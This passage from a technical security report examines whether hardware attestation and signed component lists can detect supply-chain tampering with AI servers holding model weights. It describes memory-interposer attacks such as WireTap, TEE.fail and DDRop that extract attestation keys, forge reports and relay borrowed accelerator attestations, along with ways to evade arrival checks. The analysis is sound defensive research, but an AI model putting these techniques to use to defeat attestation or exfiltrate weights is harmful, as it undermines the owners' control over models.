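### What confidential mode and newer hardware add

An operator can have attestation without confidential computing, though product descriptions often mention the two together. NVIDIA's published procedures for attesting network cards and switches through a BMC don't require the accelerators to run in confidential mode. Intel's verification software for the C programming language does require confidential mode to attest the accelerators themselves. An operator who leaves that mode off for speed may therefore get signed responses from the network equipment but none from the accelerators, at least with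 Intel's software.

The protections for memory and PCIe traffic also depend on the mode, so in normal mode a tap could read the weights even if the accelerator's firmware is genuine.

Support for large servers has improved recently. When Gu and colleagues examined the H100 in 2025, NVIDIA had disabled the use of several accelerators together in confidential mode. By June 2026, Intel listed support for attesting one to eight accelerators in a single request, for both the H100 and the newer Blackwell B200. The result contains an overall pass or fail and details for each accelerator.

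Blackwell's main additions protect data. Besides NVLink encryption, NVIDIA planned to support Trusted I/O, which lets an attested device read and write a virtual machine's protected memory directly. On the H100, the driver must first encrypt the data and copy it through a shared area of memory.

Attestation has changed less. Intel's sample attestation result for Blackwell contains the same kinds of checks on certificates, firmware and settings as NVIDIA's list for earlier accelerators, and it doesn't include any inspection of the board. For networking, NVIDIA now includes the sixth-generation NVLink switch chip and the ConnectX-9 among the devices that support attestation.

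### What a valid answer supports

A valid attestation is good evidence that whatever signed the answer has a private key that the maker certified, that the firmware measurements match the values the maker published, and that the device signed the answer after the verifier chose the nonce.

Each claim has limits. A genuine key identifies the chip that holds it, but not the board around the chip or the building it is in. An attacker may also be able to steal a key or relay another machine's answer. Firmware that matches the maker's values can still have flaws, and since the device usually measures it while loading it, the hash doesn't reveal whether an attacker later tampers with the running code. A fresh answer describes the device at the time of the request and may be out of date after the next update or repair.

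The root of trust also cannot measure its own circuits. If someone altered the chip's design before manufacture, the chip could still receive a genuine key and load genuine firmware, and its attestation response would be correct.

Attestation of an accelerator can't show whether devices have been added to the server, because the accelerator doesn't take an inventory of the server. Its measurements don't cover the copper traces on its board, the cable that leaves the case, or additions such as an extra chip on the management wiring, a recorder in a cable or a radio under a heat sink. The platform certificate, a signed list of the machine's components, covers some parts that have no key of their own, but only those that the manufacturer recorded.

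The newest version of NVIDIA's list of attestation results has an optional field with identifiers for the links between accelerators and NVSwitches. A verifier could use these to check that an accelerator is connected to the expected switches. This check would not detect a device that only copied the signals on a link, because the identifiers would stay the same.

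## What can a check at receipt detect?

A buyer can check a new server by combining attestation with a platform certificate, the maker's signed list of the parts the server had when it left the factory. The list can include parts that have no key and so cannot attest, such as memory modules. Dell, Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE) and Intel have offered such lists. *Validating the Integrity of Computing Devices* (Diamond, Grayson and colleagues, 2022; Special Publication 1800-34) describes a laboratory trial of all three at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

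### The procedure

Details differ between makers, but a full check would run roughly as follows.

1. After assembling the server, factory staff run software that reads the maker, model and serial number of each part it can find.
2. The maker signs this list and stores it in the server or on a website.
3. The buyer unpacks the server, connects it only to an isolated network and starts it from the buyer's own copy of an operating system.
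4. The buyer's software checks the signature and challenges the server to prove that it is the one on the list.
5. The software reads the parts again and compares them with the list.
6. The buyer asks every device that can attest for signed measurements and compares them with the maker's reference values.
7. If everything matches, the buyer saves the results and connects the server to the networks that carry model weights.

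Diamond and colleagues recommend running the check on a quarantine network. The buyer should also withhold decryption keys until the last step, because a tampered server could leak a key before anyone saw the check's result.

### What ties a list to one machine

An attacker might try to copy a genuine list from an untouched server to an altered one of the same model. To prevent this, the platform certificate identifies a chip in the machine, usually the TPM, that holds a private key.

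Diamond and colleagues print some fields from an HP laptop's platform certificate, which HP Inc. issued. The "holder" field identifies the certificate of the laptop's TPM, which comes from the chip maker Infineon. Other fields describe the parts, including a chassis whose maker is listed as HP and whose model is listed as "10". The platform certificate contains no key. Another laptop could store a copy of the certificate, but that laptop's TPM has a different key and could not prove that it was the holder.

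Dell's software also sends the server's BMC a challenge that the BMC can answer only with the right private key. If the answer is wrong, the check fails before the software compares any parts. The list also includes the serial number of the TPM's certificate, so an attacker who moved either the BMC or the TPM to another server would cause a mismatch.

These keys tie the list to the BMC and the TPM but not to the other parts. NCC Group's *Secured Component Verification* (2021), a security review that Dell paid for, notes that the inventory has no challenge and response of its own. At the time, the BMC and the TPM were the only parts of a Dell server that could attest. The list identified a memory module or network card by the serial number it reported, and someone who builds a replacement part can make it report the same number. Copying the number this way takes more skill than moving a sticker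 with a hair dryer, but it exploits a similar weakness.

An attacker could also swap the ordered server for another genuine one, bought months earlier to allow plenty of time to alter it. The substitute would come with its own genuine certificate, which would match it. To detect the swap, the buyer needs to get the ordered server's serial number directly from the maker instead of relying on the delivery papers.

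### The NIST trial

Dell and HP Inc. contributed laptops to the trial, and Intel contributed laptops built by Lenovo and HP. In a second phase, Dell, HPE and Intel each provided a server, and Seagate provided three hard drives. The trial included no AI accelerators. The NSA supplied software that compares a machine with its platform certificate, and the security company Eclypsium supplied a firmware scanner.

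The team worked through three scenarios: making the signed lists, checking machines on arrival and checking them again during use. For the arrival check, they started most of the machines over the network from their own operating system images, compared the parts with the certificates and scanned the firmware for unexpected or outdated versions. The Seagate drives could be checked more thoroughly than most parts. Each signed a challenge to prove it was genuine, then returned signed hashes of its firmware. Seagate gave the team the correct hashes directly, though Diamond and colleagues would have preferred a published set.

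The team also tried to make the checks fail.

| Equipment | What the team did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Intel's laptops | Used the parts file of a different machine | Validation failed |
| Intel's laptops | Used the wrong platform certificate | Validation failed |
| Virtual machine | Changed its simulated hardware | The monitoring system detected the change |
| HP laptop | Removed the cover | The laptop stopped working until an administrator unlocked it |
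| Laptops from all the makers | Updated the firmware | The scanner recorded the change |

These tests were part of the scenario about machines in use, but the first three used the same comparison as an arrival check. They show that the software detects mismatches between a machine and its list. They give little evidence of how it would perform against a skilled attacker, who would try to make an altered machine match its list. None of the tests in the report involved a hidden implant or a tap.

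Diamond and colleagues write that their analysis was not "a red-team exercise", in which testers play the attacker, and that it cannot find every weakness. They left out changes to the operating system and any protection that a customer cannot verify electronically. Some of the software was a proof of concept, and the NSA's program was not meant for production use. Checking firmware against reference values signed by the makers was planned but not yet done.

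### Do the lists cover accelerators?

None of the parts lists below names AI accelerators.

| Service | Where the buyer gets the list | Parts named |
|---|---|---|
| Dell, Secured Component Verification | The server's BMC | Main board, processors, memory, power supplies, drives, network cards, BMC, TPM; by 2023, also PCIe add-on cards |
| HPE, Platform Certificate Verification Tool | Secure storage in the server | Hardware in general |
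| Intel, Transparent Supply Chain | Intel's website, using the serial number | Main board, chassis, processor, memory, batteries, power supplies, drives, network devices, TPM |

Dell's 2020 guide did not list add-on cards and excluded InfiniBand, a type of network common in AI clusters (Dell, 2020). A later guide added "PCIe add-on cards" to the list (Dell, 2023). An accelerator that comes as a card might fall under that heading. It is less clear whether the heading covers the large boards that carry eight accelerators, because those boards do not plug into ordinary card slots.

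Release notes for the BMC firmware show that Dell added support for reading identity data from AMD's MI300X accelerators and the board beneath them, but that doesn't mean the factory signs a record of these parts. Dell's *Secured Component Verification (SCV)* page lists release notes for version 2.9.0, dated 29 September 2026, so the coverage may have changed again. A buyer should ask for the list of covered components for the exact model on order, and test that coverage by removing an accelerator.

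Buyers can partly fill the gap by asking the seller for the identity of each accelerator in each server and comparing those identities with the certificates that the accelerators provide during attestation. Without the seller's list, attestation can show that a server contains eight genuine accelerators, but not that they are the ones the maker installed.

### How each class of tampering fares

The check works best against altered firmware on a device that can attest, because the firmware's hash no longer matches the maker's reference value. The parts list alone would be much weaker, because a list that includes firmware may give only its version number, and altered firmware can report the old number. Some devices also would not run the altered code. NCC Group concluded that the BMC in recent Dell servers protects its whole operating system this way, even from an attacker who rewrites its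 flash memory directly.

A swapped card normally has a different serial number, so checking the number against the list exposes the swap. If the attacker has made the new card report the old number, the list won't reveal the swap, and the buyer has to challenge the card to sign something. The new card doesn't have the original's private key, but it may have a genuine key of its own, so the buyer must check which card signed as well as whether the signature is valid.

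An added device should appear as an extra part if it responds when the server searches for hardware, as ordinary PCIe devices must before the server can use them. Whether the software then raises an alarm depends on how it compares the parts it finds with those in the certificate. According to Dell's guide, the check will report "any swapping or removal" of the parts in the certificate, but the guide does not mention additions. NCC Group describes comparing the two complete lists, which should catch additions. A buyer can find out whether the check detects an added device by plugging in a harmless card and running it.

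A hidden PCIe device could also be designed not to respond until the check is over. The NSA's implant in Syria similarly made first contact after several months. Other devices, such as IRONCHEF's hardware implant, sit on connections that the inventory probably doesn't cover.

A server builds its inventory from the components that respond to its queries. A passive tap never responds, so it isn't listed, and both the inventory and the attestations are the same as they would be without the tap.

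The check also can't detect that someone altered a chip before the maker issued its key, because the factory certifies the altered chip and enters its serial number on the list. A chip swapped in later would lack the key, so the check would detect it.

### One server, two attacks

Suppose a server has eight accelerators, ten network cards, two processors, 32 memory modules, eight disks, six power supplies, a main board, a BMC and a TPM. Its maker signs a list of all 69 parts. Assume that 20 of them can attest, namely the accelerators, network cards, BMC and TPM. The other 49 can only report what they are.

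In the first attack, an attacker intercepts the server and replaces one network card with one that has a recorder hidden on its board. The attacker could modify a genuine card of the same model, keeping its genuine firmware, or build a substitute that reports the original card's serial number. In the second attack, the attacker leaves all the parts in place and adds a silent tap to the wiring behind a network card.

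| Change in transit | Parts that match the list, out of 69 | Valid attestations, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 69 | 20 |
| Genuine card with a different serial number | 68 | 20 |
| Substitute that reports the original's number | 69 | 19 |
| Silent tap | 69 | 20 |

A buyer who relied on attestation alone would accept the genuine card, because it has a valid key and the right firmware, while one who relied on the list alone would accept the substitute. Using both checks catches either card, provided that this model of card supports attestation. Some of NVIDIA's older ConnectX-7 cards may not, in which case the substitute would pass.

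Nothing in the table distinguishes the tapped server from the untouched one. Suppose, for illustration, that the buyer initially estimates that one server in 1,000 contains a swapped card and one in 1,000 contains a tap. If the check catches 99% of swapped cards, a pass reduces the first risk to about one in 100,000 but leaves the second at about one in 1,000. Whatever the initial estimate, a pass is no evidence against a tap that the check cannot detect.

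The attacker could also keep the original card and add the recorder to it. The card would still have its original serial number, key and firmware, so it would pass the check, as the tapped server does. An attacker with time to modify a card therefore has little reason to swap it.

### What a pass depends on

#### An honest factory record

Dell signs its list of parts late in production, so a part that an attacker planted earlier could be listed as genuine. NCC Group's review covered only interdiction and excluded compromised factories and component suppliers.

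The signed component list also has to reflect the last legitimate change. Many AI servers pass through an integrator or reseller who adds parts after the maker has signed the list. Dell's 2020 guide covered only servers shipped directly to the customer. Under the cloud version of its PC service, Dell takes no responsibility for verifying components once a device has left a reseller for the user. An integrator could sign a new list, as the NIST design allows, but the buyer would then have to trust the integrator as well as the maker.

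#### A trustworthy way to read the machine

Software on the delivered disk could show the expected result regardless of what was in the server. Dell therefore has customers download the checking software from its website and sets servers to start from the customer's network. NCC Group recommends that buyers also wipe the delivered disk and reinstall the operating system.

The downloaded software still relies on the server's own firmware and BMC for the list of parts, so Dell's version checks the BMC's key before it accepts the inventory. An added PCIe device might also interfere with the check while it is running by writing to the server's memory. NCC Group considered this kind of attack and recommended that Dell strengthen its protections. The reviewers worked from documents, source code and network access to a laboratory server, so their favourable opinion of the design is not based on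 trying to add a device to a real server.

#### Reference values from somewhere else

An attacker who has the server also has everything inside it. The list can safely travel in the server, because any change would break its signature, but the buyer should use a copy of the maker's root certificate that came by another route, as with an accelerator's certificates. HPE's demonstration server carried both the list and the root certificate so that buyers could check it offline, but an attacker might replace both with fakes. The firmware reference values and the ordered server's serial number should also come by another route.

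#### Parts without keys

If a part cannot sign anything, the check relies on what the part reports about itself. Circuit boards, plain cables and heat sinks usually report nothing, so an electronic inventory leaves them out.

The software can mark an entry as correct without having checked it. Dell warns that, with some older certificates, the software marks one TPM entry as "Match" although the expected value is "Unknown". The mark is harmless in that case, since the older certificate never recorded the value, but staff who read only the word "Match" would think that the software had compared two values.

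Thiergart and colleagues' draft for the highest security level calls for physical inspection and tests for counterfeit parts in addition to electronic checks.

### Repairs and false alarms

Most mismatches will have innocent causes. Dell's 2020 guide lists several ways to get one from a server that no one has tampered with. The customer may have switched off the TPM or the internal USB ports, connected outside storage, or turned on a feature that makes one network card appear as several, so it is best to run the check before configuring the server.

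Replacing a part also causes a mismatch, since the new part has a different serial number. In the NIST trial, Intel let the administrator upload the new configuration and then issued a new certificate. Dell, which had excluded replaced parts in 2020, now had its technicians record the change and sent the new list to its own signing service. For other machines, the trial team used a delta certificate, a signed record of what has changed since the original list. The machine's owner usually signs it, and later changes add more certificates to the chain.

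Each of these methods could also make an implant look legitimate. If the software records whatever is in the machine after a repair and someone signs the result, a tampered replacement goes onto the new list of correct parts. The owner should check the replacement against a serial number that the supplier sent separately before signing. The owner should also confirm that nothing else in the machine has changed, because a repair is a good opportunity to alter other parts.

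False alarms could be frequent in a large AI data centre, because staff often replace failed parts. Suppose they replace 20 parts a day and record 95% of the replacements correctly. That leaves one unexplained mismatch a day, or 365 a year, with no attacker involved. Staff who have dismissed hundreds of these are likely to dismiss one caused by tampering. The searchers who found the Soviet typewriter bugs had a similar problem, since some typewriters had harmless extra circuits.

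Detailed results make the alarms easier to investigate. Prowess Consulting's *What Is the Best Supply-Chain Solution to Verify Server Configurations?* compared the Dell and HPE software on servers with a mismatched part. Dell's software identified the part and gave the expected and detected details, while HPE's reported only that the platform's components were invalid. Prowess also found that a check took 31 seconds with Dell's software and about 11 minutes with HPE's. Dell uses the comparison as advertising in *Verify Servers Out-of-Band and at Scale* (2023). The gap in speed matters less than it looks, because either check takes far less time than finding out why a part doesn't match, and about a third of HPE's time went on installing the software, which a buyer can avoid by preparing a start-up image in advance, as NIST's team did.

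## Can a hidden device read data while attestation still passes?

Laboratory experiments have shown that it can. In 2025 and 2026, university researchers placed interposers between the processors and main memory of servers running confidential computing. They extracted secrets from the protected memory, including keys used for attestation, while the servers still passed attestation.

In confidential computing, the processor encrypts protected memory, which should make a tap's recording useless. Intel's SGX protects part of a program, while Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP protect a whole virtual machine.

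### Two devices for DDR4 memory

In 2020, *An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus* (Lee, Jung and colleagues) showed that a tap on the memory wiring could reveal which addresses a protected program was using, because the processor did not encrypt them. Equipment for such work was considered expensive, with a published estimate of around $170,000.

Five years later, two teams used much cheaper devices to extract data from DDR4, an older generation of server memory. *WireTap* (Seto, Duran and colleagues, 2025) used a passive interposer that only copied the encrypted memory traffic of an Intel server with SGX. The team recovered the key the server used to sign its attestations from that copy. According to The Hacker News (2025), the machine was in "fully trusted status" at the time. Keysight (2025), a test equipment maker, put the cost of the interposers in this experiment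 and the next at $50 to $1,000.

Battering RAM, from KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham, was an active device that cost less than 50 euros. It redirected some of the processor's reads and writes to memory that the attacker controlled, and it worked against both SGX and SEV-SNP. BadRAM had used a similar trick in 2024, with equipment that cost $10, according to SecurityWeek. Intel and AMD responded to BadRAM with software fixes, including a check at start-up for addresses that lead to the same place in memory. The Battering RAM device evaded that check by behaving like ordinary wiring until the server had started, after which it turns malicious "with just a flip of a switch", its designers told The Hacker News (2025).

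Battering RAM is the more worrying of the two for someone who tests a server on delivery, because that test usually happens just after start-up.

### Why encrypted memory can still leak

WireTap relied on the encryption being deterministic, which means that encrypting the same data at the same memory address with the same key always produces the same ciphertext (encrypted data). The same data produce different ciphertext at different addresses because the processor includes the address in the calculation.

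A toy rule shows the problem. It multiplies the value by 7, adds 13 times the address, adds a secret key of 29, and keeps the last two digits.

| Value written | Ciphertext at address 4 | Ciphertext at address 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 81 | 94 |
| 1 | 88 | 01 |
| 2 | 95 | 08 |
| 3 | 02 | 15 |

Suppose an observer knows that the server has just written 0, 1, 2 and 3 to address 4, and notes the four ciphertexts. If 95 appears at address 4 later on, the observer knows that the value is 2. The observer has built a dictionary and never needed the key. Address 5 would need a dictionary of its own. (Simple algebra would reveal the toy key from a few entries, which is not true of AES, the real cipher.)

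AES encrypts data in 16-byte blocks, and each block can take more than 10³⁸ values, too many to list. The method therefore works only if the observer can narrow the possibilities to a few. Model weights are a poor target because sixteen 8-bit weights fill one block, and the observer would need to have seen the same 16 weights at the same address before.

Signing keys are a better target. To sign a message, the processor repeatedly reads entries from a short table, and a secret number determines which entry it reads next. An observer with a dictionary of the table can follow the reads and reconstruct the number. With a 16-entry table, for example, each read would reveal four bits, so 64 reads would reveal a 256-bit number. The observer can then calculate the signing key from that number and the finished signature.

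Intel accepted this weakness in order to protect more memory. An earlier version of SGX, for personal computers, varied the encryption with every write and resisted such attacks, but it could protect only 512 megabytes. The server version raised that limit to a terabyte. Intel has since discontinued the older version, partly for performance reasons (Sakurai, 2026, *TEE Anchor*).

### TEE.fail and DDR5

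In October 2025, *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues) extended the method to DDR5, the memory in newer servers. The team, from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix, used second-hand equipment that cost under $1,000 in total and tested fifth-generation Intel Xeon and AMD Zen 5 processors.

The researchers recovered the Provisioning Certification Key from the Intel server by observing only one signing operation. Intel certifies such a key for each machine, and the machine uses it to certify the key that signs its attestation reports. The server had the status "UpToDate", the best rating Intel's attestation gives.

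AMD's Ciphertext Hiding feature stops the software that manages virtual machines from seeing their encrypted memory. A device on the wiring bypasses that software, so the researchers could still see the ciphertext. They extracted signing keys from a widely used encryption library inside a protected virtual machine. These keys belonged to the software running there, and the researchers did not obtain the processor's attestation key in the AMD experiment.

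In another test, the team attacked Secret Network, a blockchain system, without forging attestation. All the computers that validate the network's transactions share one master key. The team read a private key from one computer's protected memory and used it to get the master key. If an AI company gives the same decryption key to every server running a model, a thief might likewise need to tap only one server.

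### DDRop

The passive DDR5 equipment was bulky and forced the memory to run more slowly, which made it easier to notice. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, September 2026) describes a small board that works at the memory's full speed and that someone can install in minutes. The board cost under $200, according to SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses*.

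DDRop drops selected writes to memory. The processor later reads the old data, which still decrypt correctly, and cannot tell that they are out of date. Engineers call the missing guarantee freshness. On Intel servers with TDX, DDRop put a protected virtual machine into debug mode, which gave access to its memory, and also forged attestation reports. If the virtual machine had been loading a model, the model's weights would have been in that memory. The effects on AMD's SEV-SNP were more limited.

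| Experiment | Memory | Device | Reported cost | What the researchers gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap, 2025 | DDR4 | Passive | Up to $1,000 | Attestation key from an SGX server |
| Battering RAM, 2025 | DDR4 | Active | Under €50 | Access to memory protected by SGX and SEV-SNP |
| TEE.fail, 2025 | DDR5 | Passive | Under $1,000 | Attestation keys for SGX and TDX; software's keys on AMD |
| DDRop, 2026 | DDR5 | Active | Under $200 | Control of TDX virtual machines; forged attestations |

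### What a stolen key does to later attestations

Anyone who holds a certified attestation key can sign a report for any software on any computer, including one with no protection. Keysight describes these forged reports as indistinguishable from genuine ones. The verifier's nonce and reference values do not expose the forgery, because the forger can sign a fresh nonce and copy the correct hashes into the report.

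A stolen key compromises more than the machine it came from. Many verifiers accept a report from any genuine Intel processor, so a thief could buy a server, extract its key at home, and use the key to pass off other computers as protected ones. BuilderNet, a part of the Ethereum blockchain system, handles millions of dollars in value each month. Chuang and colleagues showed that a dishonest operator could read its configuration secrets and profit by trading ahead of its users, undetected.

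A service that releases a model's decryption key to every machine that passes attestation would also release it to the thief. The service could refuse any machine the company doesn't own, but this fails if the stolen attestation key came from one of the company's servers. Intel can revoke the stolen key's certificate once it learns of the theft, but the forged reports don't reveal the theft, and a passive device leaves no detectable change in the processor's firmware.

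### Borrowed reports from another accelerator

NVIDIA's accelerators sign their reports with their own keys, and none of these interposers gave access to those keys. Chuang and colleagues did not need them because they presented the attestation of an accelerator in a different computer as if it were their own.

This worked because of a separate weakness in the accelerator's report. According to *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), the report identifies the firmware and driver but not the virtual machine using the accelerator. An attacker can therefore forward the verifier's nonce to a genuine accelerator elsewhere and return a fresh, correctly signed answer.

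Normally the processor's report makes up for this by showing that the virtual machine is running the expected software, which queries the accelerator assigned to that machine. Once attackers can forge the processor's report, they can write their own software to fetch an accelerator's report from anywhere. The researchers demonstrated this on dstack, a tool for running applications under TDX. They ran a programming notebook and a chat interface for a language model without any protection, and both passed NVIDIA's attestation.

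*Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel TDX and Encrypted CVMs* (July 2026) describes a partial solution that places the accelerator's report inside the report that the processor signs. This ties the two reports together as long as the processor's key stays secret. Someone with a stolen processor key could put a borrowed accelerator report inside a forged processor report, and the combination would look right.

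### What the attacks needed

All four attacks required someone to open a server and insert a device. TEE.fail also required control of the operating system's kernel, the part with the highest privileges. The team's equipment could observe only one of the server's 16 memory channels, so the researchers used the kernel to direct the relevant data to that channel. DDRop also required control of the server's software.

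None of the devices read HBM, so they could not have directly read a model already loaded into the accelerators. Its weights and decryption key, however, would have passed through main memory on the way there. The experiments took place in laboratories, on machines the researchers controlled. They show that such a device can work, but provide no evidence that anyone has put one in a shipment.

### "Out of scope"

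Intel and AMD do not dispute the results, but hold that their products do not promise protection against physical attacks. Intel responded to WireTap and Battering RAM by citing a 2021 publication that described the limits of its memory encryption, and declined to add the attacks to the public list of vulnerabilities. In its customer notice *TEE.fail* (2025), Intel accepted that the method extended to its fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon and Xeon 6 processors, but did not change its position. AMD wrote in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it "does not plan to provide mitigations". Both companies responded to DDRop in the same way.

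NVIDIA's known exclusion covers attackers who open the H100's package, so it doesn't apply to TEE.fail, which left the package untouched and attacked the processor that the accelerator's protection depends on.

Chuang and colleagues reply that customers use these products in ways the exclusion does not allow for. The makers rely on the data centre's operator to keep attackers away from the hardware, but many customers adopt confidential computing because they don't want to trust the operator. In some blockchain networks, anyone can join with a home computer as long as it passes attestation. "We don't know where the hardware is," Daniel Genkin, one of the researchers, said in an interview carried by Wombatech (2025). KU Leuven named two other ways an attacker could reach the motherboard, through maintenance staff and through large-scale government surveillance of the kind Snowden revealed.

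The makers have a point, since they published the limit years before these attacks, and large cloud companies guard their buildings well. But the exclusion is a serious problem for using attestation against supply-chain tampering, because it assumes that no attacker has had physical access to the server, which is what the buyer is trying to find out.

Systems built on these products tend to make the same assumption. *PAL*M* (2026), a scheme for attesting properties of large AI models, uses TDX and the H100 and explicitly excludes memory interposers and swapped accelerators from its threat model.

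### Could an implant in a shipment do the same?

Someone who intercepts a server has the necessary physical access, and The Hacker News mentioned a supply-chain attack as one way to install the WireTap device. The interceptor can also easily control the kernel at that stage by running their own operating system, since the buyer hasn't installed one yet. Schneier (2025) writes in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* that TEE.fail takes three minutes, which presumably excludes preparation.

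The interceptors might not need to leave a device in the server. They could extract its attestation key in their workshop, remove their equipment and send the server on unaltered. It would pass an X-ray and every electronic check, but the interceptors could still use the key to impersonate it for as long as the key remained valid. To get a model this way, they would also have to reach the service that hands out the model's decryption key. This might be possible if a cloud customer runs that service over the internet, but would be much harder on an isolated network.

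An implant that stays in the server faces more obstacles. After delivery, the server runs the buyer's own software, so the implant would need help from something like altered firmware or a compromised BMC. It would also have to work without a researcher operating it. The bulky recording equipment from TEE.fail could hardly go unnoticed inside a server. DDRop's board is small enough, but it sits between a memory module and its socket, where a technician who opened the case might see it.

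A state could try to build similar circuits into the memory module itself. The module would look normal and could report the expected serial number, and memory modules usually have no key to prove their identity. None of the four experiments did this. Outsiders cannot easily judge how hard it would be to fit such circuits into a working module, but the drop in size and cost between 2020 and 2026 suggests that a well-funded team could do it.

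As with any other tap, a key would be much easier to get out than the weights.

### Which of these attacks have fixes?

Intel told the TEE.fail researchers that a microcode update, which changes the low-level instructions inside the chip, cannot change the memory encryption of existing processors. A full solution would need new hardware that varies the encryption with every write and checks that data are current, across a terabyte or more of memory. Intel offers an integrity mode on its fifth-generation Xeon and some Xeon 6 processors that helps against redirection attacks like Battering RAM, but it would not stop TEE.fail, which only reads memory.

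The makers do respond to attacks that work without physical access. In April 2026, researchers at ETH Zurich disclosed Fabricked, which uses altered motherboard firmware to stop AMD's SEV-SNP from setting up its memory protection properly, while the processor still reports that the protection is on. According to Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'*, the attack worked every time and could forge attestation reports. AMD has issued firmware updates. Someone in a warehouse could in principle attack a server that lacks the update by changing only its firmware, so a buyer with AMD servers should require the corrected version for a server to pass.

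A month later, *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) reported a software attack on AMD's older Milan processors that extracts the secret seed behind their attestation keys. Attackers can therefore steal attestation keys from some AMD processors as well as Intel ones, and they do not always need an interposer.

### Tying an attestation to a known machine

Makers can't repair the memory encryption in existing servers, so several groups have tried to establish which machine is answering and who controls it. Chuang and colleagues suggest that customers accept only specific processors known to be in secure places. Intel similarly advises those who rely on a platform to understand its physical protection, and says that owners can show which platforms they control.

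Sakurai's TEE Anchor puts this into practice. Every processor with one of the main confidential computing technologies includes a unique chip identifier in its attestation evidence. The organisation that runs the server signs a certificate for that identifier. A verifier carries out the normal attestation, then checks that the identifier in the evidence matches the one in the certificate. On the TDX and SGX systems Sakurai tested, the extra step took about five milliseconds.

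A key stolen from a server elsewhere would fail this check, because the maker's certificate ties the key to the chip it came from. The organisation can also withdraw its certificate for a suspect machine without waiting for Intel or AMD. Intel has a comparable scheme for SGX and TDX, called Platform Ownership Endorsements. AMD can issue a signing key that identifies a particular cloud company.

Other proposals try to establish where the hardware is as well as who owns it. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) links a virtual machine's report to one physical server through the server's TPM. The Proof of Cloud Alliance keeps a shared register of processors and their verified locations, and its members may have to see a machine in person before adding it. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) uses timing to recognise an individual accelerator and estimate where it is on the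 network. *Attestable Audit* (2026) instead recommends that a neutral third party host any machine whose attestations matter, so that nobody with a motive to cheat can open it.

Checking the machine's identity would also help against relay attacks on network connections. Research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden found that an attacker can divert a connection from an attested server to a compromised one without the client noticing. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reported that the team tested seven ways of tying an attestation to a connection, and none prevented this. Sakurai argues that certificates for known machines would reduce the danger, because the attacker would need a compromised machine that the organisation had also certified.

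An intercepted server could satisfy that condition. It ends up in the right building, belongs to the right owner and has the chip identifier the owner expects, so the owner would certify it along with the others. Sakurai excludes this case and leaves the organisation responsible for its own supply chain.

Sakurai suggests resetting the server's attestation secrets when it enters service, as a precaution. Intel provides a factory reset for SGX that can do this. A reset could defeat interceptors who copied the key while the server was in transit and left nothing behind, provided the verifier then rejected the old key. If they had left a working interposer in the server, they could use it to try to steal the new key too.

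## Can checks during deployment catch or defeat what was missed at receipt?

A server that passes its arrival check may spend weeks in a storeroom, then go through installation, updates and repairs. Repeating the attestation can expose firmware changed during that time, but not a tap that was in the server from the start. Operators therefore also encrypt the data, which makes a tap's recording useless even if no one finds the tap.

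### Repeating attestation

Each repeated check uses the same exchange as before, with a new nonce. On the GB200 switch tray, NVIDIA lets the verifier request signed measurements from each root of trust on demand. The request starts a background task, and the verifier collects the result when the task finishes, so an operator could schedule the check for every tray in the building. Thiergart and colleagues call for continuous verification, with tamper-evident logs.

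How often an operator should attest its servers depends on how fast an attacker could work. Suppose the operator attests every server once a day, and someone alters a BMC's firmware just after a check. The BMC could send out a one-terabyte model within hours, and a key almost at once. Even hourly checks would be too slow to prevent the key's theft, but the operator would still learn from them which key to replace, which server to examine and when the theft could have happened.

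Scheduled checks also leave a gap, because most devices measure their firmware as they load it. An attacker could start a server with altered firmware, steal something, then reinstall the genuine version and restart before the next check, which the server would pass. To close the gap, the operator can attest the server after every restart, withhold the weights until it passes, and investigate any restart nobody ordered. The operator should also check a server when it leaves storage and after installation, repair or an update, since each gives someone access to the machine.

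Settings need repeated checks as much as firmware does. Gu and colleagues assume that an attacker who controls the host or the BMC can change an accelerator's confidential computing settings. A server that encrypted its PCIe traffic on delivery might therefore stop after a later reset, with no obvious sign. The accelerator's signed report includes its current security settings, so a verifier that checks them would detect the change.

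### Why a tap keeps passing

A passive tap doesn't change the attestation reports, so attestation misses it for the same reason every day. A year of successful daily attestations is no better evidence against a tap than the single pass at receipt. Repetition would help if each check had an independent chance of finding the tap. With a 1% chance each day, the operator would find it within a year about 97% of the time.

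Repeating checks is more useful against a device whose behaviour changes. A hidden PCIe device that did not respond to the inventory on arrival may have to identify itself later, when it starts to use the server's connections. The operator should therefore repeat the inventory as well as the attestation. Repeated inventories would still miss a device that never responds to them, such as the memory interposers in the laboratory experiments.

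### Releasing the key only after attestation

Operators can also make attestation a condition for getting the weights at all. A typical arrangement works as follows.

1. The model's owner encrypts the weights and stores the key in a key service, a program on a separate, well-guarded machine.
2. The AI server starts a protected virtual machine, which creates a temporary key pair and includes the public key in its attestation report.
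3. The key service checks the reports from the processor and the accelerators, including whether confidential mode is on and debugging is off.
4. If everything passes, the service encrypts the model's key with the virtual machine's public key and sends it.
5. The virtual machine decrypts the weights in its protected memory and passes them to the accelerators over encrypted PCIe.

A server whose measurements show altered firmware never gets the decryption key, so the encrypted file is useless to whoever altered the server. This works even if nobody notices an alert in time.

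The key service holds the key permanently, and the virtual machine holds it while the model loads or for as long as the software keeps it. An attacker who tampered with the key service's hardware could obtain every model key it holds, so this hardware deserves especially careful inspection. The arrangement also fails if someone can forge an attestation, as researchers did with keys they extracted from Intel servers.

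Refusing a key has no effect on a server that already has the weights. If a later attestation fails, the operator has to stop the server and clear its memory. That can be expensive during training, because the failure of a single server can halt a run that has lasted for weeks, as Guo and Tomlinson point out. An operator who has seen many false alarms may be reluctant to automate this.

### Encrypting the links

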